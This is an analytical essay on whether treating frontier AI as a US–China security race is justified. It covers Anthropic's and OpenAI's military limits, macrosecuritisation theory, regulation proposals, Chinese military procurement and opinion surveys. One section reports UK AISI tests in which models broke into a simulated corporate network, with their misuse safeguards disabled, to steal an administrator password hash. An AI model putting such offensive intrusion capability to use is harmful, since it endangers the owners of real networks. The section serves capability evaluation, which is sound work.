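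Frazier's argument starts with the cost of frontier models. Google spent more than $100 million to train its Gemini model, and he cites an estimate that the cost of training leading models was growing by a factor of about 2.4 each year. Few companies can afford that, so faster government purchasing mostly benefits the handful that already lead. As agencies use these companies' models in more of their work, they come to depend on the companies staying solvent and the technology continuing to improve.

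Frazier cites Boeing as a warning. It was the fourth-largest American defence contractor and one of only three companies competing to launch national security satellites, so its commercial troubles became a national security problem. Congress had to consider overseeing its defence programme or monitoring its finances.

Other critics argue that companies and security agencies have an incentive to keep the threat alive. A supplier that warns about China can win contracts and lighter regulation, and a security agency that accepts the warning can justify a larger budget. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argues that merging economic and security goals gives American AI companies the patronage of their own government and perhaps of other governments. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with past cases in which groups with privileged information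 and a narrow interest exaggerated foreign threats. These warnings need not be dishonest, since people can sincerely believe claims that benefit them.

The comparison with the arms industry is imperfect. Missile makers depend on governments, while AI companies have a large civilian market and could more easily survive losing a military contract. AI companies also disagree about what the threat from China requires, as the dispute over chip sales shows, so any interest they share in that threat does not extend to every policy.

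A defender could add that the government, as a powerful customer, can oversee developers by demanding tests that no ordinary buyer could. Frazier answers that the government needs a choice of suppliers before it can bargain over safety or civil liberties. He wants more companies to compete for contracts, and he wants the government to buy only thoroughly tested models for weapons, even if they are slightly less advanced. The second proposal answers the race argument better, because having more suppliers would reduce the government's dependence on any one of them but would also give more companies a reason to hurry.

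### What would break the chain

The fourth step in the chain would fail if China's military orders, secrecy and state control of computing grew at the same rate whether Washington escalated or relaxed, because American framing would not be driving them. The Trump administration has relaxed one policy by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes this as a sign that the United States has not raced consistently. But the policy change is a poor test of China's response, because the chips themselves help Chinese developers go faster.

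The third step would fail if officials who spoke of a race still let failed safety tests delay the systems they wanted. To test the fifth step, someone could ask those officials in advance what evidence would lower their estimate of the threat. If they take a Chinese advance as proof that the race is on and a Chinese lag as proof that racing works, nothing China does can count against their belief.

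Critics also make their theory impossible to refute if they treat Chinese restraint as proof that there is no race and Chinese acceleration as proof that the framing caused one. The order of events can distinguish between the two explanations. The critics need cases in which American escalation came first and China then did something it had not already planned, preferably with evidence from Chinese documents or officials that the American move was the reason.

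Even a successful demonstration of that kind might come too late to support Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's advice. If the framing did turn a fictional race into a real one, the United States would face a rival that was racing, and they accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race.

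## Positions in between: limited supply, shared security and ordinary regulation

Some people and companies accept parts of both the defenders' and the critics' cases. Some AI companies serve the armed forces but refuse certain uses. Some scholars agree that advanced AI is a security matter, but think the danger is to humanity as a whole rather than to one state. Others want governments to manage AI as they manage aircraft and medicines, without emergency powers. These views can be combined. Amodei wants to arm democracies, withhold his company's models from two military uses, and have AI developers regulated much like aircraft makers.

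### Limited supply

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) makes the best-known case for limited supply. It was published in February, while the Pentagon was pressing suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. A week later the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei supports most military work and accepts that the Pentagon, not a company, makes military decisions. The armed forces already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He refuses only to supply it for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved.

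Amodei objects to surveillance on political principle. American agencies can legally buy detailed records of people's movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine millions of individually unrevealing records into a picture of anyone's life. In his January essay, he added that the government could probably record every public conversation without breaching the constitution, and that AI would make the recordings practical to sort through. He considers such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it is legal. Better models would make it more intrusive, so he has no reason to drop this exclusion as the technology improves.

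Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons is mostly about the present state of the technology. He writes that they may be critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are too unreliable and would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He offered to help the Department make them more reliable, but it did not accept. He also says these weapons need oversight and guardrails that don't yet exist. If developers and the military solved both problems, his statement would give Anthropic no reason to keep refusing. He does not say what error rate would be low enough, or who would measure it.

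Amodei also fears that fully autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. Greater reliability would increase that danger. For this reason he wants a ban on fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, ideally including their use by the police, although he sees a legitimate case for them against foreign enemies. The exclusion in Anthropic's contracts could therefore end for foreign wars while his argument for a domestic ban still applied.

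OpenAI published its own principles for national security work in July 2026. It also rules out mass domestic surveillance, but its limit on weapons depends on human judgement and accountability as well as reliability. A more accurate model would still not meet that standard if nobody was responsible for what it did.

OpenAI's limit may allow more than Amodei's, because OpenAI does not require a human decision on every action. People can decide in advance what type of target a system may engage, where, and for how long. For example, a commander might authorise a swarm of drones to attack any tank inside a marked area for two hours, and answer for the result without approving each strike. That could satisfy OpenAI's principles, subject to the extra scrutiny it promises for targeting systems, while Amodei might well call the same swarm fully autonomous. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is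 stricter than its principles, because it rules out using the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

The two companies also differ on surveillance. OpenAI opposes "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring, along with abuses such as retaliating against people for exercising their rights. A bulk data programme that Congress had authorised and limited might pass that test, whereas Amodei complains that the law already permits too much. Both companies accept foreign intelligence work, so neither extends its exclusion to people abroad. They reason that a government that spies on its own people weakens their ability to hold it to account. This explains why citizens get special protection, but it gives no protection to foreigners under the same surveillance.

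People who want elected authorities to decide on military AI can object that a supplier has no mandate to set these limits. Amodei replies that the Department is free to choose another contractor, and he promises a smooth handover if it does. This is a fair answer, because declining to sell a product is different from interfering in an operation. But one company's refusal can achieve little, since the Pentagon can take the excluded work to a supplier with fewer restrictions. Only a law could bind every supplier and any model the government builds for itself. OpenAI supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses, and Amodei wants Congress to stop agencies buying bulk data for surveillance. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in November that OpenAI's restrictions still applied, but did not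 specify which military uses the company wants Congress to address.

### Shared security

Security language usually sets one state against another. Buzan and Wæver (2009) explained in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* that this is because states can easily portray each other as threats, but it is hard to find an audience for a threat to everyone. They introduced the term macrosecuritisation for security claims on a larger scale than the state. In the debate about AI, the thing to be protected is usually humanity, as in the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

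Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, studied why such appeals tend to fail. His dissertation, whose abstract is reproduced on the memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers the 1940s attempt to put atomic energy under international control, the Biological Weapons Convention, and AI since 2014. He argued that the outcome depends on the great powers because no world authority can act on humanity's behalf. They have room to agree if they see a technology mainly as a danger to everyone, but if they see it as a matter of national security, their fear of the rival outweighs their fear of the technology. Sears thought that which view they took depended on how stable the balance of power was, which domestic groups had influence, and what leaders believed about the threat.

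Critics have used this theory against Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essay as national securitisation because it sets out to protect the "free world", represented by the United States, mainly from China. Critics who follow Sears go further and argue that Aschenbrenner presents national securitisation as inevitable while helping to bring it about. If superintelligence itself is the threat, the United States and China face a common danger and could consider a moratorium or a joint international project. Treating AI as a contest for national survival makes both options much harder to propose.

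These critics also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan to build a lead and then give up part of it for safety. Security establishments have been slow to notice when they were ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and Americans later worried about a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Officials who had argued for years that survival depended on staying ahead would have to change their minds just when their lead was most valuable.

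The critique is more convincing against Aschenbrenner's claim of inevitability than for the alternatives. Governments can choose how they describe AI, but describing it as a common danger would not give either side a reason to trust the other to keep a treaty.

There are also historical reasons for doubt. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* concludes that every attempt to macrosecuritise nuclear weapons or climate change has so far failed. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on Sears's work, examines how the atomic bomb became entrenched. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, by the same author, explains that leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time people widely recognised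 the danger, governments had organised themselves around the weapons and would have found them hard to give up.

The same author argues that a danger can persist because it is small in any one year. Suppose the chance of nuclear war were 1% a year. A leader who served for five years would have about a 95% chance of leaving office without one, but the chance of a war within a century would be about 63%. Competition in AI could be similar if each new model brought large profits and only a small added risk of disaster.

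Supporters of shared security can reply that the conditions for failure that Sears described can change, and that a state may protect humanity for selfish reasons. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of biological weapons. The United States ended its programme because it wanted to reduce the risk that its adversaries would acquire such weapons, and states negotiated the convention only after they had begun to disarm for reasons of their own. With AI, a government afraid of terrorists might make developers limit what their models can do in biology, which would make other countries safer too. Even a policy aimed at a rival can help, since protecting model weights from Chinese spies also keeps them from criminals.

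This reply is strong where governments fear the same third party, or fear losing control of AI themselves, but weaker where each hopes to use AI against the other. The United States gave up biological weapons because it judged itself safer without them, and a government that expects AI to decide wars will make the opposite judgement. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells themselves warn that a state might attack a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead.

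### Ordinary regulation

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells would rather treat AI as a normal political issue. They want governments to assess its risks openly and to common standards, update the rules as the technology changes, and coordinate with one another, without using exceptional powers. They accept that a national security approach can produce swift and effective action in some settings, but warn that it also lets officials bypass normal decision-making and divert money from other priorities, and that states may use it to expand their power without justification. They also think the calmer language of risk can make insecurity seem permanent.

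Ordinary regulation can still be strict. Amodei's proposal follows the example of the US Federal Aviation Administration. He proposes compulsory tests of the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model only on those four grounds, with protections against political favouritism. It could do all this without naming an enemy. By contrast, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think governments would probably need to securitise AI before they could register, monitor and control every system above a certain level of capability.

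Normal politics may be too slow to keep up with AI. Amodei points out that four years ago AI models could barely write a coherent line of code, and that Congress can take several years to act. He thinks governments' current steps are at least a year behind the technology.

Legislating earlier also has a drawback. Amodei argues that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write good rules, and that a fixed list of requirements would probably have missed the most important ones. He says Anthropic had this problem with its own voluntary safety policy, and that requirements of little value can take up 95% of the effort spent on compliance. He calls this the Collingridge dilemma, in which people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and test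 results, and asked for binding rules once the risks were clearer. That was a reasonable way to learn, but it took time, which Amodei now says is short.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells acknowledge the tension between urgency and careful rule-making but do not resolve it. A legislature might partly resolve it by passing one law that creates a regulator and lets it revise its technical tests without further legislation. Emergency powers would let officials act faster, but they would still have to work out what to test for. Amodei supports ordinary regulation for now, but he thinks that AI may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, perhaps soon, and that governments may then need more aggressive measures.

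A faster regulator would still have limited authority. The Federal Aviation Administration does not certify fighter jets, because the armed forces do that themselves. An AI regulator with the same limits could block the public release of an unsafe model but have no say over a classified version. National rules would not bind China or other rival states either, so people who favour ordinary regulation still need a way to address both problems.

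### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement among all these camps is about values, such as how much power a company or a state should have. Much of it, though, depends on questions of fact:

- **Military power and China's aims.** Would a lead in frontier AI decide who wins a war, and is China racing for such a lead? Shared security would be easier to achieve if either answer were no.
- **The effect of the framing.** Does calling AI a national security race change what the public and officials support, or would the rivalry have produced the same policies anyway?
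- **The pace of military adoption.** How quickly have the US armed forces taken up frontier models, and have they done so because the models meet a military need or because officials fear falling behind?
- **Chips and data centres.** Does treating them as security assets strengthen national defence, or does it mainly help companies expand?
- **Company limits.** Can an AI company keep its exclusions once it depends on defence contracts, or once the government threatens to punish it?
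- **Safety.** Does attention from security agencies bring better testing and protection, or does it give officials a reason to accept unreliable systems?
- **Cooperation.** Can states that are competing for an advantage in AI still reach agreements that they can check and that both will keep?

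## Does frontier AI decide military power, and is China racing for it?

Aschenbrenner's claim that a lead of one to three years could win a war concerns superintelligence, which nobody has built, so no experiment can test it yet. Researchers can use today's models to test a narrower question, which is what a better model lets an armed force do that a worse one does not. The clearest results come from cyberattack, because a military hacking unit could use a new model almost as soon as it got access, without waiting for factories to build anything.

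### Breaking into a hardened network

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended network. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had completed the institute's hardest network so far.

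Zero Energy simulates the computers of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, it had no planted way in. As Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the task, each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login credentials for it. The goal was to take over the research division's Windows systems by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. AISI gave the models only that goal. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defences, and built or repaired their own tools.

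Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. A Windows feature that guards stored credentials was off, and the software lacked the latest security patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly. AISI called this "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have initial access to a network, but provides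 much less evidence about whether they could gain that access.

How much these conditions matter depends on the attacker. A criminal using a public model would have to get past its safeguards, but a state that had built or stolen a model could remove them. The lack of active defenders is a bigger limitation when judging military use, since an enemy would presumably guard its most important networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could help the models.

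*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a separate evaluation by Irregular, used real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation, solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult tier.

Even a successful break-in is several steps away from a military victory. An attacker has to find the system that matters, stay hidden and disrupt it at the right moment, and the defender may restore it within hours. The defender can also use the same models to find weaknesses first. Codebreaking could be more consequential, because a state that could read its enemy's encrypted messages would have a serious advantage. In the week of AISI's announcement, the US National Security Agency described discoveries by frontier AI companies, alongside possible advances in quantum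 computing, as a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, according to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*. The agency did not report that anyone had broken a military code.

### Small models that matter in war

Much of the AI in weapons is far smaller than frontier models. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy rests on the mistaken belief that security risks grow with the computing power used to train frontier language models. They say officials adopted computing power as a measure because chips are easy to count and control. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, addressed the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks but set its threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations, regardless of what a model could do.

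Gupta and Reddie's best example is Ukraine, whose armed forces are deploying models with millions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. These models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models. They run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin computers, which are about 14 times less powerful than the H200 chips whose export to China is in dispute. They also cite Zhousidun, a dataset from China for training software to recognise the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither case involves anything near the threshold in Biden's order.

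These examples show that an armed force can get useful military AI without a frontier model, but not how much it would miss by not having one. Zhousidun is weaker evidence than Ukraine's deployments, because a dataset shows what somebody wanted to recognise but not whether anyone built a working weapon with it. A third example, DeepSeek's R1, suggests instead that American export rules had gaps, because DeepSeek trained it on chips that complied with them. R1 is itself a large language model, so it isn't evidence that armed forces can do without one.

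*The LLM Mirage* and the AISI result conflict less than they seem to. Gupta and Reddie count an AI system as weaponised if somebody uses it to cause harm, or if it has an immediate capability to do so, whatever its developer intended. One such capability they cite is generating "zero-day" exploits, which attack flaws unknown to the software's maker. The Astra models may well meet that definition. Gupta and Reddie also want governments to judge models by live tests of dangerous capabilities, and Zero Energy is roughly that kind of test.

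The AISI result suggests that frontier models add substantial capability, because GPT-5.6 Sol, itself a very capable model, never solved the network that its successors solved every time. The result doesn't show that computing power made the difference, since the models may also differ in their data and training methods. Together, the two pieces of evidence suggest that frontier models matter most for open-ended work, such as finding a route through an unfamiliar network, while small models are enough for a narrow task repeated many times, such as recognising a ship. A country that fell behind at the frontier would be at a disadvantage in open-ended work but could still field dangerous drones.

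A lead also has to last long enough for armed forces to use it. Alvin Graylin points out in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that armed forces need models that have been tested, certified and built into their systems, and that American accreditation for classified work can take more than 12 months. A rival that catches up sooner than that may have a comparable model before the leader's troops can use theirs. This argument is strongest for command systems and weapons, and weaker for cyber operations and codebreaking, where a small specialist unit might use a new model within days.

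Better tests could narrow the disagreement. AISI plans to run Zero Energy again with two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Adding a skilled defence team with its own AI tools would make the test more like war. For planning and targeting, a military could run the same exercise with a frontier model, a year-old model and no model, against opponents free to adapt. If the year-old model did about as well as the frontier model, a short lead would be worth little outside cyberspace. If each new generation won by a wider margin, Aschenbrenner's argument would look stronger, although it would still depend on what happens to nuclear deterrence.

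### How far behind China is

Public estimates put the leading Chinese models two to seven months behind the leading American ones. Graylin gives the lowest figure, two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, but doesn't say how he arrived at it. He notes elsewhere that recent Chinese models came within a few percent of American ones at about a tenth of the price.

AISI's measurements are more useful for judging military power because they test cyberattack. They compare closed models with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, and the leading open-weight models in the comparison are Chinese. In 2025, AISI found that the open models were 6 to 10 months behind. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* later reported a gap of about four months on AISI's main measure and about seven on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2, from the Chinese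 company Zhipu, roughly matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The best closed models in that comparison were GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, so it does not cover the jump to Astra. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* reports a British forecast that open-weight models may reach comparable cyber capabilities in 2027.

A long run on one of AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. Extra attempts help if the weaker model sometimes succeeds, but repeating an attempt under the same conditions doesn't help if the model always fails, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on Zero Energy.

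A gap of a few months is well short of the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks democracies could secure. America's lead in computing power is much larger. Colin Kahl, who headed policy at the Pentagon under Biden, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that American firms had roughly 70% of the world's AI computing power and Chinese firms about 10%. The United States can therefore train bigger models and serve more users. This could lengthen its lead if AI research comes to depend on running very large numbers of AI systems as researchers, as Aschenbrenner expects. So far, Chinese companies have stayed close with far less computing power.

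### What China says it wants

China's main economic programmes for AI focus on wide adoption. The government's AI+ initiative, launched in August 2025, promotes AI across industry, science, consumer products and public services, and the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) continues that emphasis. This fits the broad economic aims of the 2017 plan.

Chinese companies' behaviour also fits. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) finds that most Chinese labs publish their models' code and weights and charge much less than foreign competitors. Wider use leads to improvements, which attract more users. By March 2026, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family. Luong treats openness as a national choice, whereas Graylin thinks it emerged from commercial competition, with Alibaba seeking cloud customers and DeepSeek trying to attract researchers. Graylin accepts that the state can still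 direct these companies when it sees a vital interest at stake, so the two may disagree mainly about whether the state or the companies moved first.

In either case, publishing weights is an odd way to pursue a decisive strategic advantage, since American companies can study and copy the results. Beijing's handling of chips also suggests that it is not pursuing one. After Washington allowed sales of the H200 to China, the Chinese government required companies to get its approval before buying any, and Graylin cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that Nvidia had sold none by spring 2026. A government that expected a few months' lead to settle the balance of power would probably have taken the chips. But Beijing may have refused them because it was preparing for a long contest and did not want to depend on its rival. Chinese companies may also stop publishing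 weights if they pull ahead, since they would then have less reason to publish.

### What China's armed forces are buying

Military documents give a different impression. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) describes its modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, "informatization" (networks and data) and "intelligentization" (AI and other emerging technologies). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) connects this to two ideas in PLA doctrine. In "system destruction warfare", China would paralyse an enemy by striking the communications, sensors and command systems its forces depend on. In "multi-domain precision warfare", AI would help find those weak points and direct the strikes.

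Probasco and colleagues, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined more than 9,000 requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for tools to predict social unrest from news and social media, to match intelligence from several sources to a target's location, and to make and detect deepfakes. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft or other airborne devices at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests were for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. The PLA also hopes AI advice will make up for what it sees as weaknesses in its officers.

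The 9,000 requests cover virtual reality, smart manufacturing and data storage as well as language models, and they show what the PLA wanted rather than what it got. Most had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. But the researchers could see only unclassified documents, so the most sensitive projects are probably missing.

Contract awards are better evidence of adoption. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* counted 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, won by 1,560 organisations. Only 338 of those won more than one, which looks more like widespread experimentation than one concentrated national project. Established defence suppliers led, but civilian companies and research institutions also played a significant part. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army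 to rival the US* reports that 764 of the contracts in the CSET study went to nontraditional vendors.

The PLA began seeking language models more recently. A Reuters report in the Taipei Times (2025) found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of documents over six months that explicitly asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* also found requests for models from Alibaba and iFlytek, and concludes from three years of documents that the PLA is actively adopting commercial language models. Contractors don't need the developers' cooperation, because they can download open-weight models and adapt them.

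At least one Chinese company, DataExa, sells a language model made for military use. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes the model, Tianji, which DataExa launched in 2023 for planning missions, allocating forces and compiling intelligence. Its versions range from 7 billion parameters to more than 130 billion, and the 130-billion version appears to need only six Huawei chips. Patents show larger ambitions. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* describes a 2024 application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military model on reports from spies, intercepted signals and satellite images. However, patent applications cost little to file, and many of the inventions they describe never reach an army.

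Together these documents strongly support the defenders' premise that China will use AI for military purposes, but they give little support to the further claim that China is racing for a lead that would let it dominate everyone else. One would expect any large military preparing for a possible war with the United States to work on finding American submarines and speeding up staff work.

The dates also help test the critics' argument that American race talk provokes China. The requests from 2023 and 2024 came before the Trump administration declared a race for "global dominance", so that language cannot have caused them. Earlier American moves could still have had an effect, because the requests came after the American chip controls of October 2022. But China's 2017 plan had already called for AI to strengthen national defence, which suggests that much of this would have happened anyway.

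### Whether anyone can win

Kahl argues that the United States and China are competing in four different contests: building the best models, controlling computing infrastructure, setting the technologies and standards that other countries use, and putting AI into physical things such as robots, factories and weapons. Leading in one does not guarantee a lead in another. He thinks the most likely outcome is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States keeps its edge in the most advanced services while China spreads slightly weaker, cheaper models around the world and builds AI into machines and infrastructure.

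Graylin reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that leads disappear quickly. He notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years, and that OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well in cybersecurity as Anthropic's Mythos. But both of those companies are American, so the second example shows only that a single company's lead may be brief. A national lead could last longer.

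Kahl's argument is weaker if AI can speed up its own development, as is Arbel and Tokson's argument that leads fade. The country with the best models could then use them to design better chips, robots and weapons, and America's 70% share of computing power could matter more than China's strength in manufacturing.

Bipolarity would not remove the military danger. A country that does not lead in AI overall can still gain a temporary advantage in one area, such as cyberattack or submarine detection, and be tempted to use it in a crisis.

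### Signs that China had begun to race

The clearest sign that China was racing to build superintelligence would be state control of computing power. A government that wanted to get there first would probably take chips from competing companies and concentrate them in one or two projects, even if that left fewer for the factories and services that AI+ is meant to help. China's labs still compete for customers, and the state appears to have put more effort into getting them to use Chinese chips than into making them merge.

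Secrecy would be another sign that China is racing. The case for a race would be much stronger if the leading labs stopped publishing weights and papers while their models kept improving, or if prominent researchers moved to military institutes and stopped attending conferences. One closed model would be weak evidence, since ByteDance already keeps the model behind its Doubao chatbot closed for commercial reasons.

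China may have a secret programme, which procurement notices would be unlikely to reveal. But Chinese companies hold only about a tenth of the world's AI computing power, so a programme large enough to overtake the American labs would need either a great many of their chips or a large hidden supply. Missing chips, unexplained data centres and unusual electricity use would be better evidence of such a programme than speeches, and officials who say it exists should be able to point to them. Intelligence agencies are better placed than outside researchers to look for these signs.

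## Does calling AI a national security race change opinion and policy?

Critics who say the race framing matters may mean that it changes what the public supports, that it changes what officials do, or that officials and companies use it to justify policies they already wanted. All three could be true, but each needs its own evidence. If the framing is mostly used as a justification, persuading politicians to stop talking about a race would achieve less than the critics hope, because politicians could find another reason for the same policy.

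### Adversaries and catastrophes

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells labelled passages in their 25 American texts with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often pairs of codes occurred together. They applied the "militarization" code 575 times. It occurred with "adversary" 18 times and never with "catastrophic". The "regulation" code occurred with "catastrophic" 19 times and with "adversary" once.

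Critics would expect this if people who discuss military AI think mainly about enemies, while people who worry about disasters think mainly about rules. But 18 is only about 3% of the militarisation codings. Word choice could also explain the zero. Scientists used "catastrophic" repeatedly in their international statements on AI safety, and Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells did not see the same usage in American government documents. The codings also depend on a text's subject. Militarisation made up 43.7% of them in a Congressional Research Service report about AI and national security.

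*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) gives slightly better evidence of persuasion than word counts, which cannot show whether the words persuaded anyone. It traces an idea from one group of speakers to another in Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses set out what the study calls "AI nationalism", which links unfettered AI development to American values and assumes competition and hostility between countries. A number of senators then also linked unfettered development to American values. They may well have believed in this link already, since the NSCAI had given Congress a similar message in 2021.

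Voters seem a less likely source of the language. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million public Twitter messages on AI with messages from the two Congresses that sat between 2017 and early 2021. It used time-series models to test whether the topics the public discussed predicted what members of Congress talked about later. Public discussion predicted later congressional attention to AI only when it was about AI's economic side. The data end before ChatGPT made AI a familiar subject, so the pattern may have changed.

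### Experiments on public opinion

The best-known experiment on messages about an AI race is in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a 2019 report by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. They randomly assigned some Americans to read one of three short news articles. In the first, a senior National Security Council official argued for heavy investment in AI to stay ahead of China. The second quoted Elon Musk and warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war. The third gave the same warning but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

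Respondents then said whether the United States should invest more in military AI, even if doing so worsened an arms race, and whether it should cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article had little effect on their answers. The article quoting Musk reduced agreement with military investment by 27%. The article quoting Hawking had little effect despite making the same claim about war, so the result may depend on the messenger or the wording as much as on the warning.

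The experiment cannot measure the effect of the race framing, because every respondent, including those who read no article, first read that "leading analysts believe that an AI arms race is beginning". The prompt added that the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for purposes such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. The nationalist article may have failed because its argument was unconvincing, or because the prompt had already persuaded anyone who was open to persuasion. A new version would need a group that never read about a race.

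Gallup found a much larger shift in a 2025 poll. *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 39% of Americans supported developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked what the United States should do if other nations developed such weapons first, support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32%. Strong support rose by 13 points to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, which gives the sample as 3,128 adults. Gallup conducted the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Transformer lists among the groups that appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking on China.

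The poll shows that some people would rather the United States did not start building these weapons but would want it to follow if a rival did. It does not test framing, because Vigers and Lall do not describe any random assignment. Respondents were also reacting to a supposed fact about other countries rather than to the word "race". The result still matters to the critics' argument, because a politician who convinces the public that a rival has moved first might gain about 14 points of support, whether or not the claim is true.

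The kind of enemy named may matter less. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Whether the opponent was a terrorist group or an aggressive state had no significant effect on support for autonomous weapons. The researchers also varied what people read about targeting risks, and responses to that information were similar in all four countries. Every participant read about an enemy, so the experiment doesn't show how people would respond to a scenario without one.

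### Fear of China and support for military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, on how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. These ranged from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. Trust in China had no clear association with support in any of the nine countries, although people who distrust China should be more supportive if fear of China were driving support. Distrust of Russia was associated with greater support in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland.

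The best predictor of support for military AI was a belief that AI benefits society. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, compared with 0.17 points for a similar scale of hawkishness, meaning acceptance of military force. The researchers were surprised that people who saw AI as riskier were also slightly more supportive, by 0.10 points. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may think their own army cannot do without a dangerous technology, which would be the security dilemma at the level of individual opinion. They also suggest that these people may simply regard AI as important, for good and ill. We can't determine from a survey taken at one time which explanation is right, or whether race talk affected anyone's answers.

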